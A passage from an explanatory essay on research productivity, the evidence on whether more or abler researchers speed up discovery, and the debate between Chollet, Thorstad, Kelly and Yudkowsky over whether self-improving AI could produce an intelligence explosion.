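Duplication could explain the whole decline only if λ were 0, which would mean that eighteen times as many researchers discovered no more than the original number would have. Changes in institutions could explain it only if a laboratory in 2014 achieved an eighteenth of what a laboratory of the same size would have achieved on the same problem in 1971. Both are hard to believe, so harder problems probably account for some of the decline. But β is 0.2 only if they account for all of it. If duplication were responsible for half, β would be 0.1.

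Alexander also thinks the loss of easy results is the main cause. An alchemist discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century by studying his own urine. To make element 117, an international team needed a rare isotope from Tennessee, a reactor and an accelerator in two Russian cities, and theorists around the world to interpret the data. Alexander argues that bad universities can't explain the decline, because it seems to stretch back to ancient Greece and extends to sport, where marathon records have not fallen faster as the number of runners has grown. This is a good reason to doubt that recent changes in universities explain the whole decline. It is much weaker evidence about the decades since 1970, when institutions could have made an existing decline steeper.

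He also mentions the possibility that a few exceptional people make most discoveries and would enter a field however large it was. Expanding the field would then add mostly researchers who contribute little. The equation can't distinguish this from duplication, because both reduce λ.

### Data that could separate the causes

Sudden changes in funding would help to identify duplication. Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers in a field for five years and then withdraws the money. If duplication is the problem, results per researcher should fall as soon as the newcomers start work and recover when they leave. If the easy results are gone, cutting the number of researchers won't bring those results back. Most existing data series show effort rising smoothly alongside technology, so we can't use them to distinguish the two explanations. Records of rival teams that independently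 made the same discovery would measure duplication more directly, if they also included the teams that abandoned their work after a rival made the discovery first.

One could test whether institutions have become worse by comparing laboratories that work on the same problem at the same time under different rules. A chip company that falls behind competitors with similar budgets has probably become worse at research, since all of them face the same physics. This comparison would also answer Nintil's question about Intel. If worse institutions have lowered research productivity, a reform in one country that cut the time scientists spend on grant applications should raise productivity there and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

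The best way to test whether easy results run out is to compare old and young fields within the same institutions. If problems become harder as a field advances, research productivity should fall as the field progresses and rise again when a new method opens up new problems. The rise in cancer research productivity before the mid-1980s fits this pattern, as does the rise in disruptive AI research after 2014, when such research declined in most other fields. But young fields may also attract abler people, so the comparison would have to follow the same researchers as they move between fields.

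## Whether abler or more numerous researchers discover more

The economic data on research productivity cover whole industries, where the number of researchers, their ability and the difficulty of their problems all changed together. Other studies come closer to isolating one of these factors. Psychologists and economists have tested teenagers and followed them into their careers, and political upheavals have suddenly added researchers to some fields or removed them from others. Only rough estimates of population and output exist for the distant past, but they cover the longest acceleration on record.

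### Test scores in youth and later discoveries

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students solve six problems worth seven points each. The organisers publish the scores long before anyone knows which contestants will become mathematicians. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. About 22 per cent earned a doctorate in mathematics, and 0.2 per cent, or roughly nine people, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

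The average score was 16 points out of 42. After allowing for a contestant's country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A contestant who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) above another would publish roughly 30 per cent more papers and receive about 50 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

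The differences were largest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. There were only 145 such gold medallists, so the exact multiple depends on a few people, but even half that multiple would be a very large gap.

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the comparison to the physics, chemistry, informatics and biology Olympiads and to 126 scientific awards. Olympiad participants made up 5 per cent of the prize winners, and about 1.8 per cent of IMO gold medallists had won a major prize. A later version of the paper (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) put these figures at 10 per cent and 3 per cent. The estimates evidently depend on how one counts. They also vary by field, since the 2024 draft found no prize winners from the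 biology Olympiad and only one from chemistry. The biology Olympiad began only in 1990, so its former contestants have had less time to win prizes.

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The study selected its subjects by giving an American university entrance test to children of about 12 or 13. In 2010, Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and Benbow compared more than 2,000 participants who had scored in the top 1 per cent for their age. About 25 years after the test, those in the top quarter of this group had about three times the odds of holding a patent as those in the bottom quarter, and about five times the odds of having published scientific or technical research. In a separate group of 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 44 per cent had doctorates by their late thirties. These results count against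 the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold.

High ability still leads to discovery only occasionally. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Philippe Aghion and others that used Finnish men's scores on an army entrance test. About 1 per cent of the men became inventors, and scoring in the top tenth raised that chance by 2 to 3 percentage points, so well over nine in ten of the high scorers never patented an invention.

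A high score could also help a career directly, by building a teenager's confidence or opening the way to a better school. Agarwal and Gaule mention this possibility but say they cannot test it directly. Prizes are also a limited measure because their number is fixed. At most four people receive a Fields Medal every four years, however many good mathematicians there are. If a future winner had gone into banking instead, someone else would have received the medal, and someone else might have proved the theorem a few years later. The Olympiad studies are therefore good evidence about who makes the most celebrated discoveries, but weaker evidence about how many discoveries the world would lose without those people.

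### Talent without opportunity

Agarwal and Gaule found that, compared with contestants from high-income countries who had the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, published 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations. If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had produced as much as those from high-income countries, the whole group would have published about 10 per cent more papers and received about 17 per cent more citations.

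Contestants from poorer countries might have trained harder, in which case an equal score would reflect less underlying ability. But rich countries generally have better training camps and materials, which would bias the comparison the other way. Some contestants from poorer countries may also have chosen careers that paid better than mathematics.

Far more talent probably goes to waste before anyone reaches an Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but won 64 per cent of the gold medals in this period, about ten times as many per head as the rest of the world. The rules exaggerate the gap, since each country may send only six contestants, whatever its population. Within the United States, Alex Bell and others found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median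 income.

Some of this loss looks avoidable. Calaway, in a job-market paper, finds that mathematics teachers who run clubs and competitions can identify exceptional students and guide them towards scientific careers, and that many such students have no mentor. But access to teaching may not be enough. In a randomised trial of advanced mathematics training, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) found large gains among students who kept up with the course, but offering students a place did not reliably lead them to keep up.

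The average ability of researchers can rise without any change in human biology if a society finds and trains more of its brightest children. It can also fall if a growing research sector recruits people for whom research is a second choice.

### Rising test scores and falling research productivity

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. He reported in 1984 that Americans had gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, which is almost one standard deviation (15 points). In a 2015 review of 271 samples from 31 countries, Pietschnig and Voracek found an average gain of about 2.8 points per decade.

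If the American gain had applied equally at every level of ability, the share of people above 145 on the old scale would have risen about fourteenfold. Yet research productivity would have fallen to about a tenth of its starting level over the same 46 years if it had declined at the average rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy. Flynn noticed a similar puzzle in the Netherlands, where military recruits' scores rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. He argued that a gain in intelligence that large should have produced a cultural renaissance, but he found no sign of one, and the number of Dutch patents had fallen.

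The obvious explanation is that IQ tests overstate how much intelligence rose. Scores rose most on abstract puzzles and less on vocabulary and general knowledge, which suggests that schooling and modern life made people better at a particular kind of problem. The gains may also have been small among the people likely to become researchers, although Wai and Putallaz found in 2011 that American students in the top 5 per cent had made gains in mathematics much like everyone else's. Or researchers may have become abler, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of their problems. The Flynn effect shows that a large rise in measured intelligence can coincide with a long fall in research productivity, but given these explanations, it doesn't show that ability is useless for discovery.

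Genetic change is unlikely to have caused such quick gains. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that the rise and later fall in Norwegian scores both appeared among brothers in the same families, which points to environmental causes.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Their arrival comes close to an experiment on the effect of adding researchers, because the Soviet authorities had isolated them from the West for decades and the two countries had specialised in different fields. Soviet mathematicians had published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose fields overlapped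 heavily with Soviet work to those whose fields did not.

The émigrés published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, against about 7 for the Americans already there. Yet Americans in Soviet-style fields began to publish less. An American whose work overlapped completely with Soviet fields published an estimated 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work did not overlap at all, or 2.2 fewer over the whole period, which is about a third of an average American's output. Many of the affected mathematicians moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing.

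To find the effect on the total, Borjas and Doran projected how much the Americans would have published if their earlier careers had continued as normal.

| Papers per year | Projected without the influx | Published by Americans | Published by émigrés | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,245 |
| 1992–2008, by a second method | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | 7,831 |

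The actual total was slightly below the first method's projection and slightly above the second's, and neither difference was statistically significant. The new arrivals' papers seem to have replaced American papers more than they added to the total.

The influx of mathematicians is a poor test of whether more mathematicians produce more mathematics, because American universities created few extra posts for them. The number of full-time faculty in mathematics departments that awarded doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990 and 1994, and it fell at the leading institutions. Journal space was also limited, which restricted how much the number of published papers could rise. Citations to the combined group were somewhat higher than projected, which is weak evidence that better papers had displaced less interesting ones. A better test of how discovery responds to research effort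 would be a case in which jobs and journals expanded along with the number of researchers.

### Dismissals and deaths

The reverse happened in Germany. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed more than a thousand university scholars, most of them because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestors. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings just as unevenly.

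Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the importance of people and facilities. When a department lost 10 per cent of its human capital, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and did not recover in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. But these were science departments of the 1930s and 1940s, and modern physicists may depend much more on facilities such as accelerators.

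Much of the damage from the dismissals fell on the next generation of researchers. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal if faculty quality was one standard deviation higher. *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, found that an established professor's productivity did not depend on the quality of his local colleagues, but did depend on the quality of his co-authors.

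These findings all concern output at German universities. Many of the dismissed scholars continued their research in Britain or the United States, so the world lost less research than Germany did.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died mid-career. After the deaths, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. In a 2019 study of 452 such deaths, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that scientists who had never worked with the dead scientist then published about 8 per cent more in that scientist's field, and that an unusual number of their papers became highly cited. They suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. An eminent scientist can therefore help close colleagues while discouraging others from entering the field. Neither study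 measures what the field gained while the eminent scientist was alive, and we can't observe what it would have discovered without them.

### Simultaneous discovery

Crivello argues in the blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that civilisation advances about as fast as its fastest member, because one Columbus, Darwin or Einstein is enough to open up new territory for everyone else. He concludes that brainpower is the bottleneck at the frontier of knowledge, and that machines abler than humans would remove it.

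Two of Crivello's own examples, Darwin and Newton, are among the best-known cases of more than one person reaching the same result. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, and Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton. Crivello also cites Columbus, but in 1500, eight years after Columbus's first voyage, Pedro Álvares Cabral reached Brazil, apparently by accident, while sailing to India.

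In their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention tends to appear once a culture has the necessary components, whoever is working at the time. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. He thought that most discoveries would be multiple if the first publication did not make other researchers abandon the problem.

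Merton still thought genius mattered, because one genius does the work of many lesser researchers. He noted that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that it had taken some 30 other scientists to match them. Others would eventually have got Kelvin's results without him, but it would have taken more people.

### What chance predicts

The psychologist Dean Simonton showed that multiple discoveries need not mean that any particular discovery was inevitable. Imagine a large set of possible discoveries and many researchers who reach for them independently, each with a small chance of success. The number of people who find a given result then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events:

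P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

P(k) is the share of possible discoveries that exactly k people make, and μ (mu) is the average number of discoverers per possible result. In 1979 Simonton fitted this formula to 579 recorded multiples and got the best fit with μ at about 0.8.

| Independent discoverers | Number predicted | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,361 | not observable |
| 1 | 1,088 | not counted |
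| 2 | 435 | 449 |
| 3 | 116 | 104 |
| 4 | 23 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 |

The fit is close, although under the formula nobody makes 45 per cent of the possible discoveries (the first row). There can therefore be hundreds of multiple discoveries in a period when nobody makes almost half of the discoveries within reach.

By the same formula, duplication reduces the return to extra researchers. If research effort doubles, μ rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and the share of results that someone finds rises from 55 to 80 per cent. Twice the effort produces only about 1.45 times as many discoveries, because more people find things that others have already found. Poor communication makes this worse. Borjas and Doran mention that in January 1962 NASA announced a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary, which Soviet rockets had found in 1959 and translated journals had already reported.

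How much one genius speeds up a discovery depends on who else could make it. Suppose four researchers could each solve a problem, at an average rate of one solution every 20 years. Together they need 5 years on average. Adding a genius who works four times as fast as any of them would cut this to 2.5 years. If only one ordinary researcher could solve the problem, adding the genius would cut the average wait from 20 years to 4.

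Lists of multiple discoveries tend to contain crowded problems, because a result is listed only if at least two people found it. They omit results that one person found and nobody else was close to finding, as well as results beyond anyone's ability. Compilers also disagree about when two discoveries are the same. The lists are good evidence that many famous discoveries would have come soon without their discoverers, but they provide little evidence about problems that no human has been able to solve.

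### Population and technology over the long run

If one more genius often makes little difference, a larger population might make a great deal. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers a million years. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention. In its simplest form, the growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

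growth rate of A = c · N

A is the level of technology, N is population and c is a constant. This is the idea production function, assuming that the whole population counts as research effort and that ideas do not get harder to find.

Kremer added the assumption, from Thomas Malthus, that population grows until food per person falls back to subsistence. Output is A · N^a, where a is below 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Holding output per person at subsistence means that N rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−a)). If land accounts for a third of output, so that 1−a is one-third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Those people invent more, which supports more people again:

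growth rate of N = c · N / (1−a)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Acceleration can continue even as discoveries become somewhat harder to make. With the same share for land and no duplication, it continues as long as β is below 3. The estimate for the modern American economy is a little over 3, which would have stopped the acceleration. The difficulty of discovery may have risen more slowly in the past, or the modern estimate may be too high.

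Kremer found that the growth rate of world population rose with its size for most of history. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended the hyperbolic curve of past growth in *Science* and calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The pattern ended in the 1960s, when growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year. Growth has since fallen below 1 per cent, because people had fewer children as they became richer. Population took 123 years to grow from one to two billion, 47 years to reach four billion and another 48 to reach eight.

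Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, before regular contact resumed. By his figures, the Old World then had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The order fits this prediction, but there are only a few regions, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. The estimate of 14 million people for the Americas is lower than many others, but even 50 million would give a density of 1.3, well below that of the Old World.

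### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Robin Hanson, another economist, divided the same history into three periods of exponential growth in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which covered two million years of world output. Output doubled about every 225,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or less under industry. Growth was thus about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and at least 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson wrote that this weakly suggested another such period would begin within a century, in which output might double in days. The evidence is weak because there have been only two past transitions.

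David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a smooth curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy and added random shocks, so that a run of good or bad centuries would not by itself contradict the model. The growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raised the growth rate by nearly half. Extended forward, the central curve reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this impossible result as a sign that growth is unstable and that something outside the model must eventually stop it, rather than as a forecast. Growth since the 1970s has been slower than his curve implies.

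Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that most figures for early periods are little more than guesses, and that they cannot show whether growth sped up steadily or jumped with the spread of farming and again with industry.

Published estimates can't establish whether the world's population grew or shrank between AD 1 and AD 1000, let alone whether growth was accelerating. The US Census Bureau's summary gives a range of 170 to 400 million people for AD 1 and 254 to 345 million for AD 1000. In the most extreme cases, population grew by 0.07 per cent a year, if the lowest figure for AD 1 and the highest for AD 1000 are right, or shrank by 0.045 per cent a year, if the highest for AD 1 and the lowest for AD 1000 are.

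The output series are not an independent test. For the years before about 1800, their compilers mostly multiplied estimated population by an estimated income per person that hardly changes, so errors in the population figures carry over into the output figures. Garfinkel's criticism weakens the claim that one law governed the whole process, but it doesn't refute the overall acceleration, since growth in the twentieth century was far faster than in any earlier millennium.

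Forecasts of growth depend on which account is right. In Kremer's account, growth sped up because more output supported more inventors, and it stopped speeding up when richer people had fewer children. Anything that again turned output into researchers, such as AI systems that can do research, could restart the acceleration. If growth instead came in a few jumps, the next jump depends on a change comparable to farming or industry, and two examples are too few to estimate when that might happen.

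### Growth without abler brains

On either account, knowledge accelerated over the past ten thousand years with little change in the human brain. There were more people to make discoveries, and they developed better ways to store and share them.

The sharing of knowledge is harder to measure than population, but losing it can do harm. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and catching fish some time after the sea cut them off from Australia. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a few thousand people had too few skilled teachers to preserve difficult techniques, although others think the Tasmanians had less use for them. More recently, the First World War split scientists into two camps that largely stopped reading each other's journals. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that scientists who had relied most on leading research from the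 other camp published less afterwards.

Better sharing of knowledge can also speed up discovery. Dittmar (2011) found that European cities with a printing press by 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the next century than similar cities without one, though city growth is only an indirect sign of new knowledge. Borjas and Doran found that when the Soviet Union opened up, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled, and even papers from before the collapse gained readers. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

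## The argument from steady past progress, and the replies

Knowledge has accelerated over the past ten thousand years, but in the last century a fast-growing research workforce has produced only steady results by several measures. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, used the recent part of the record to argue that a self-improving AI would not set off an intelligence explosion. He expanded the argument in a 2017 essay and repeated it in a podcast interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. It has five steps:

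1. Science already improves itself, because its results include computers, instruments and theories that help scientists make the next discoveries.
2. The resources of science have grown exponentially. By the estimates Chollet cites, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then rose roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century.
3. Important results have nevertheless arrived at a roughly constant rate.
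4. So a system can improve itself without exploding, because each advance makes the next one harder or exposes a new bottleneck.
5. A self-improving AI would be a system of the same kind, so it would not explode either.

Chollet supports the third step partly with his own judgement. He doubts that physicists understood their subject 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and thinks physics may have advanced slightly less in those fifty years than in the fifty before. He wrote that computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, while the available algorithms were only a few times better. He later added Collison and Nielsen's survey of Nobel Prize discoveries as data, but it could not show how many good discoveries each decade produced.

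Even so, Yudkowsky grants much of this step. He answered the 2017 essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), and broadly agreed that science had progressed linearly in recent history. He attributed this to human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified agent. He and Chollet therefore disagree mainly about the last two steps.

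In the interview, Chollet compares the fourth step to friction. A machine built to keep accelerating would still reach a top speed, because air resistance would grow with its speed. In science, the resistance comes from having more to learn, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive experiments to run.

Chollet also suggests that progress is steady because the scientific community expects linear progress and adjusts its spending to maintain it. If investment fell and progress slowed, easier discoveries would be left over and someone would step in to make them. But this explanation weakens the fifth step. If people choose how much research to do by the pace they expect, the steady pace partly reflects their expectations. A company that could add research labour cheaply would have no reason to stop at that pace. Chollet told the AI Podcast that his argument was an intuition and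 "not like a mathematical proof".

### Chollet's two models

In 2012 Chollet backed the argument with two small models. The first simulates a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100 points. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially.

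The second model describes an AI that studies AI and builds each discovery into itself. If its first discovery has an impact of 1 and each later one has half the impact of the one before, the total impact approaches 2 but never passes it. The AI's speed depends on this total, so it levels off while the discoveries keep shrinking, and progress fades to almost nothing. Chollet allows that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. He also calculates that exponentially growing computing resources could keep progress linear.

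The second model therefore depends on impact falling by a constant factor, and the first model doesn't support that. With a constant factor, the third researcher would have achieved only about 120 points, not 246. The results fit a square-root rule much better. If costs and impacts are spread evenly over their ranges, the first k researchers together should achieve about 816 × √k points, which gives 816 for the first, 338 for the second and 259 for the third. The rule holds until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the total impact.

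Under a square-root rule, four times the effort gives twice the results, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2 in the idea production function. Exponentially growing effort would then produce exponentially growing results, at half the rate, until the field ran low on discoveries. An AI whose research speed rose in proportion to its knowledge would progress at a constant rate instead of stagnating. That isn't an explosion, so the corrected model supports Chollet's conclusion, though less strongly than he thought. But a different spread of costs and impacts would give a different β, and Chollet says he chose an even spread because he had no data.

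### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more cautious argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He asks what growth an intelligence explosion would require. Its advocates usually imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

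Thorstad considers such growth implausible, though he does not claim it is physically impossible. He argues that its advocates therefore need strong evidence and haven't supplied it. His main reason for doubting it is that good ideas get harder to find. Besides Moore's Law, he cites drug research. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

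One reply is that machines may not face the limits of human researchers. Thorstad accepts this for the burden of knowledge, since AI systems can store far more than a person can learn. But he compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. On this view, machines would face the same shortage of easy discoveries as human researchers.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to escape diminishing returns altogether, but it does not establish that progress must slow. If each discovery also improves the tools for research, the next one may come sooner even though it is harder to make. The outcome depends on whether the tools improve faster than discoveries get harder. Thorstad points out that a small rise in difficulty becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement, but so does a small improvement in the tools.

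He also argues that a single bottleneck can halt an explosion. If a computation takes ten hours and a programmer makes nine of them instantaneous, the computation still takes one hour, so it runs only ten times faster. Likewise, if AI development depends on a step that takes years, such as building a chip factory, progress can accelerate only so far while that bottleneck remains. But a tenfold increase in the pace of research would still be enormous.

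Thorstad's last argument is that growth in computing power does not bring equal growth in intelligence. Studies of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that if intelligence had grown as fast as computing power, computers would have been 33 million times more intelligent in 2022 than in 1972.

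However, whether performance has grown linearly depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that Elo ratings in chess are a logarithm of playing strength, defined by the odds of winning. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Nobody has shown that either scale measures intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also weakens any prediction that intelligence will double in a certain number of months.

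### Kelly on experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks discovery is limited by the need for experiments and data. In 2008, on his blog The Technium, he criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that nobody could learn how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent would still need a particle collider to find new particles. Simulations can run faster than nature, but researchers must check them against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

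*Think Twice* (2013) replies that researchers can often get experimental results sooner by running each experiment faster or more efficiently, running many in parallel, and choosing the most informative ones first. Laboratories already use robots to run large numbers of chemical and biological tests at once. *Think Twice* also argues that people have often failed to use what they had. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people on board was in 1783.

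Suppose that developing a drug takes six years of thought and planning and four years of trials. A machine that thinks instantly would cut the total from ten years to four. If it also chose experiments so well that only half the trials were needed, the project would take two years, five times faster than before. But no number of parallel trials can show within a month whether a drug prevents a disease twenty years later. To find out that quickly, researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts the later result, and it takes time to confirm that the sign is reliable.

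Kelly's argument is therefore strong in subjects such as ageing, where some experiments have a minimum length, but weaker elsewhere. Mathematicians need no physical experiments, yet the record of conjectures shows no explosion of solutions, so waiting for data can't be the only thing keeping human research steady. Kelly expected a superhuman AI to accelerate discovery significantly, and denied only that the discoveries would be instant.

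### More minds and better minds

Yudkowsky's main objection is that history shows the effect of adding more human minds, not better ones. Humans used agriculture, science and computers to make further discoveries, but they never used them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to build larger, faster or better-designed minds, so its growth could be far steeper than ours.

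To explain how much this might matter, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of k new neutrons, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

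He then describes three possible returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence. In the first, which he calls a fizzle, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. With a base-10 logarithm, 1,000 units of work gain 3 units of performance, and reinvesting those 3 raises the total only to about 3.001. In the second, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. In the third, an AI improves itself so much and so quickly that it leaves the rest of the economy behind.

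Yudkowsky argues that human evolution gives some support for high returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which one might have expected if each improvement in the brain were much harder than the last. He calls this summary incredibly oversimplified. The comparison is also weak evidence about research, because the improvements that are easy for natural selection differ from those that are easy for engineers.

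Chollet argued that if raw intelligence were so powerful, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have solved the major outstanding problems. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains share one basic design, so even the difference between an average person and Einstein is weak evidence of what another design could achieve. He compares this to using the smartest chimpanzee to judge whether humans can reach the Moon.

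He also gives examples from games. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum and were led by four strong players. A crowd can therefore lose to one person despite having far more brain tissue. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human Go players within three days, starting from the rules and without studying any human games. These cases refute the idea that human civilisation is already near the limit of what anyone can achieve on every problem, and Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be an exception.

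Progress in Go may be a poor guide to progress in science. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, and the rules determined exactly who had won each one. Researchers can rarely find out so quickly and with such certainty whether an idea is right.

Yudkowsky is more convincing when he rejects Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers are no faster. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would have to wait for their programs to run. The figure is invented, but it is hard to believe that faster thinking would make no difference.

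The idea production function cannot settle this dispute. It has no separate term for ability, so the historical values of β come from adding researchers with similar brains. Yudkowsky has good reason to doubt that the same values apply to better minds, but he has no measurement of how much the values would differ.

### Exponential growth and accelerating returns

Chollet's opponents also say that progress has not been linear. In his 2017 essay, Chollet claimed that no complex real-world system can grow exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refutes this. Crivello makes a similar argument using world population and output per person since 1500. Because output per person already adjusts for population, he takes its growth to show that productivity itself has grown.

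Chollet's critics are right that constant-factor growth is possible, but that doesn't contradict his claim about discovery, because economic output also includes the contributions of extra machines and workers. In Philippon's model, output per hour curves upwards even while productivity grows linearly, so Chollet and his critics could both be right about the same economy. Dividing output by population doesn't remove the effect of having more researchers either, because one inventor's idea can raise everyone's income. Even if knowledge did grow exponentially, its percentage growth rate would be constant, whereas an intelligence explosion needs that rate to rise.

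Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technological progress speeds up, and a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. In a 2001 essay, he supported this with the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy. That number kept rising as computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He estimated that it doubled about every three years at the start of the twentieth century and about every year by the end.

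Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. The twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The first decade would bring 20 years' worth, the second 40 and the third 80, and the ten decades together would bring 20,460.

Each new field brings a new supply of easy discoveries, which answers the part of Chollet's argument that concerns a single field. Chollet had considered this reply. He treats each new paradigm as a discovery drawn from a larger but finite pool, so paradigms also become harder to find. Nobody can count the technologies that remain to be invented, so neither assumption can be checked directly.

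A better objection to Kurzweil is that his curve for computing leaves out the research effort behind it. Moore's Law lasted only because that effort kept growing, and if the growth stops, there is no reason to expect the curve to continue. His broader evidence is a list of milestones, but the exponential version of the milestone curve predicted several that did not happen.

### When results create researchers

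Most of these arguments depend on the idea that if AI does the research, better software could let the same computers do more of it straight away. The modern record is different, because a better chip or a new theorem does not create more mathematicians or engineers. Rich societies can hire more researchers, but they have to train them first, and their populations no longer grow just because technology improves. Crivello makes this point in answering critics who complained that AlphaGo used about a megawatt, as much power as 50,000 human brains, when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He replied that nobody can turn 50,000 people into one great player, whereas anyone with enough computers can run a million copies of a good AI.

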